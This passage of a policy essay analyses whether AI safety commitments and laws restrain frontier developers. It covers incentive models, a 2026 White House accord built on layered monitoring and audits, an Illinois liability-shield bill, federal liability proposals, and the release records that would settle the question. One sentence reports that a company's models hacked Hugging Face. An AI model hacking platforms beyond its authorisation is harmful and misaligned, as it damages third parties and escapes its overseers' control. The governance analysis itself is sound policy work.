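| Developer: 0.25; specialist: 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
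| Developer: 0.50; specialist: 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25 of safety because a safer product earns more. The rule in the second row requires a total of 0.40, less than the 0.50 they were already providing. But the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 whatever happens, so it does no safety work. The specialist does all of it and stops at the minimum. Safety falls by a fifth, and the developer is slightly better off.

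In the third row, the developer can no longer leave all the work to the specialist, and safety returns to 0.50. Everyone is better off in the fourth row. Each company is willing to do more if it can rely on the other to do the same, and the rule requires both to do so. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

The rule backfires only if the developer moves first, the two share revenue, and the specialist still finds it worth staying in business. The rule must also be weak. In this example, a requirement of 0.50 or more for the specialist cannot lower safety, though it can leave the specialist with no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version, for any split of the revenue, some weak rule backfires. In a simulation that added performance and three specialists, a weak rule for specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three specialists' fields.

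This argument about incentives uses no data from real developers, and it assumes that companies always comply and that customers pay more for safety. Where customers cannot tell how safe a product is, the developer may do little safety work even without the rule, so the rule would displace less of it. Still, the argument is a good reason to be wary of laws that make hospitals or small companies responsible for a model's safety while requiring nothing of the company that built it.

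### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the chief executives of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Each company is supposed to have four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks the controls.
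3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent board committee that oversees the results.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. It has no penalties, does not require the companies to publish their audits, and contains no terms on how fast they may develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

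The companies have a more favourable reading. They say they are committed to the four layers, and according to the text, it may make sense to turn these into law later. An outside auditor who reports to an independent committee could catch problems that a product team would rather overlook. In early December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, while minimum standards for the internal controls were due a month later. The first auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should check for.

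In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks whether the Accord would slow the race. In his model, three developers move from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, but a slower developer may lose the market to a rival.

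A developer slows down by another month only if the delay reduces the total hazard by more than

**N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

Suppose there are *N* = 3 developers, a reward loses *r* = 0.25% of its value for each month of waiting, and the prize makes up a share *π* = 0.5 of a developer's expected payoff. If *κ*, which measures how strongly arriving earlier improves the chance of winning, is 7.5%, the hurdle is about 8.3%. If the three had to move together, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because nobody could gain by getting ahead.

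| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race, with 5% spent on safety | 50% | 75% |
| They race, with 25% spent on safety | 75% | 54% |
| One developer almost stops, the others race | 35% for the others | 57% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

In another test, Gan makes safety research 25% more productive. The additional safety work leads developers to race faster, but the risk still falls. The chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 66%, compared with 63% if developers did not respond. The faster race cancels about a quarter of the benefit, so this is partial risk compensation.

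Gan concludes that the Accord would not slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much from speed as before. This follows almost directly from his assumption that audits affect safety work but not speed. If a bad audit led a board to postpone a release, the Accord would slow that company down, but the model cannot show how often this would happen.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. The 75% comes from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also reports a version that starts from 25%, in which a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. The common rule is close to a complete halt in capability research, and he does not count what customers would lose by waiting. The comparison between rows is more useful. Restraint by one company lowers the risk, but only about a quarter as much as the same restraint would if everyone had to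 follow it.

### The Illinois liability shield

Company frameworks permit the release of a model, and an Illinois bill would have added protection from lawsuits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had published certain safety documents and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly.

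The bill defined a critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing.

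The developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on the new model's test results, though it could redact trade secrets. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, its risk thresholds and the actions it "may take" if a model reached them, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of these. The developer could skip the documents if it did not expect the new model to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. It could instead qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety code or by letting a federal agency test its models.

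Recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk, so the shield would have protected many developers who were merely careless. Suppose a $4 million fix would cut the chance of a $2 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, preventing $10 million of expected harm. A developer would buy the fix if it had to pay for the disaster regardless of fault, or if a court would consider it negligent not to. Under the bill, a developer that skipped the fix would owe nothing unless a court found the decision reckless.

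The shield also created a strange cutoff, because a careless developer could have owed damages for an accident that seriously injured 99 people but not for a similar one that injured 100. American exchanges create a similar incentive when they cancel only the largest trading mistakes.

Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has helped draft stricter liability bills, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, whose work on insurance favours the spread of new technology, also thought the bar was very low. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

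OpenAI's role in SB 3444 is disputed. Cutinello, reporting on a hearing for the Daily Line, called the bill an OpenAI initiative, and Transformer reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, described it the same way. After criticism in April, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in May that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state and national rules, and that the company had been silent about the liability shield.

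There is some support for that explanation. In August 2025, OpenAI's Lehane (2025) had asked California's governor, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, to let companies meet state rules by following federal or international ones. SB 3444 included such an option. But the liability shield was the bill's main provision, and OpenAI testified for the bill without objecting to it, so people could reasonably think the company agreed with it.

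SB 3444 never left committee. On 22 May the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed a rival bill, SB 315, which requires the largest developers to follow a published safety framework and have outside auditors check that they do. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The legislature had added a clause that gives private citizens no new right to sue under the law, so the state attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

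The shield never took effect, so it cannot have sped up a release. The episode is evidence of what one developer was willing to support, and of how quickly its position changed once the provision attracted attention.

### Liability proposals in Washington

Some members of Congress want to make developers easier to sue. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would do this for third parties, meaning people other than the developer's customers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This matters because a stranger injured by an AI system has no contract with its developer and no chance to choose a safer product. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described the act in October as draft legislation.

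Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a narrower bill that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Covering both would avoid one problem in Laufer and colleagues' model, where the developer leaves safety to the company that uses its product.

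A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models. In return, it would override state AI laws, so developers would face one strict regulator instead of many. Whether this makes them more cautious depends on how willing the regulator is to block models and which state protections disappear.

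According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, Anthropic's draft federal bill would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. The threshold leaves out most everyday harms, such as a chatbot's bad advice to one patient.

In November the White House proposed to limit regulatory liability for firms that report incidents. This could be useful, because cyber insurers struggled for years to learn from attacks that companies kept secret. If reporting reduces a fine but victims can still sue, the firm still has a reason to prevent incidents. If reporting also ended victims' claims, the policy would work much like the Illinois shield, except that firms would gain protection through a report instead of a safety protocol.

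### Restraint or permission?

The best evidence of restraint is that companies increasingly restrict access to models that can help with hacking or biology. These restrictions reduce the companies' sales and follow fairly closely from the frameworks' provisions on dangerous capabilities. It is harder to show that commitments have delayed releases for long, because companies rarely publish their target release dates.

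Evidence that safety commitments make releases easier is mostly indirect. Developers' frameworks allow release once safeguards pass, and developers have loosened some conditions under competitive pressure. Public support for safety rules can also improve a company's image. In August 2026, OpenAI backed California's safety law, SB 53, a month after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company said it wanted to raise standards across the industry. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought the endorsement might also reassure regulators and investors and hinder competitors.

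Those motives are compatible, because a costly rule can both make models safer and help a company that can afford to comply. Nothing in this episode shows that OpenAI released a model sooner because it supported the law. The experiments on moral licensing, where the effect was clearest in front of an audience, do not show this either.

Competition is a simpler explanation for most fast releases. A company that expects a rival to launch next week has a reason to hurry with or without a safety framework. Frameworks probably matter most for models near a threshold, where managers are unsure whether to release and a successful safeguard test can settle the question.

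### Rules that would keep the restraint

The strongest case is for keeping developers liable for harm their models cause even after they meet a safety requirement. Even after publishing a safety protocol, a developer knows more about its model than a regulator does, and liability gives the developer a reason to use that knowledge. If legislators fear that large claims will block useful products, they can limit very large awards or require insurance without excusing careless developers altogether.

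Another sensible rule is to pair new safeguards with a limit on use. A developer could begin with a small group of approved users and expand only after independent reviewers had examined any incidents. This limits the damage from faults that the tests missed, and it stops the developer from treating a new safeguard as a reason for immediate, unlimited release. The drawback is that some people who could benefit from the model will have to wait.

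Standards should apply to developers as well as to the companies that adapt their models, and where possible to all the leading developers together. The arguments for both come from theoretical models rather than observed releases, but it is plausible that companies do less safety work when they can leave it to others, and that they find it hard to hold back alone. The argument for publishing audit results is less formal. A secret audit can improve a company's decisions, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

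### The release records that would settle it

Developers already have most of the information needed to find out whether their commitments slow releases or ease them. For each major model, including those they never released, an independent body would need to see:

- The planned release date and intended users before safety testing began, and each later change.
- The date and result of every test for a dangerous capability, including failed tests of safeguards.
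- Who wanted to release, delay or restrict the model, who made the decision, and what reasons they gave at the time.
- Any change to the framework between the start of testing and the release, and any rival's launch in the same period.
- The number of users and uses at each level of access, with incidents and successful attempts to get round the safeguards.

If commitments restrain developers, companies should release models that cross a danger threshold later than planned, or to fewer people, while keeping similar models just below the threshold on schedule. If commitments make releases easier, there should be records of models that managers had intended to withhold but released once the safeguards passed. Reviewers could also check whether companies loosened their conditions within weeks of a rival's launch.

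Planned release dates can be misleading, because a company that expects a long safety review may build it into the schedule. The records should therefore include plans from before the framework applied and the reasons for any extra time. Because there are only a few leading developers, a handful of unusual releases could also distort the averages. Reviewers would learn more from reading the decisions case by case, starting with the models that came closest to a threshold and those for which the company changed its mind.
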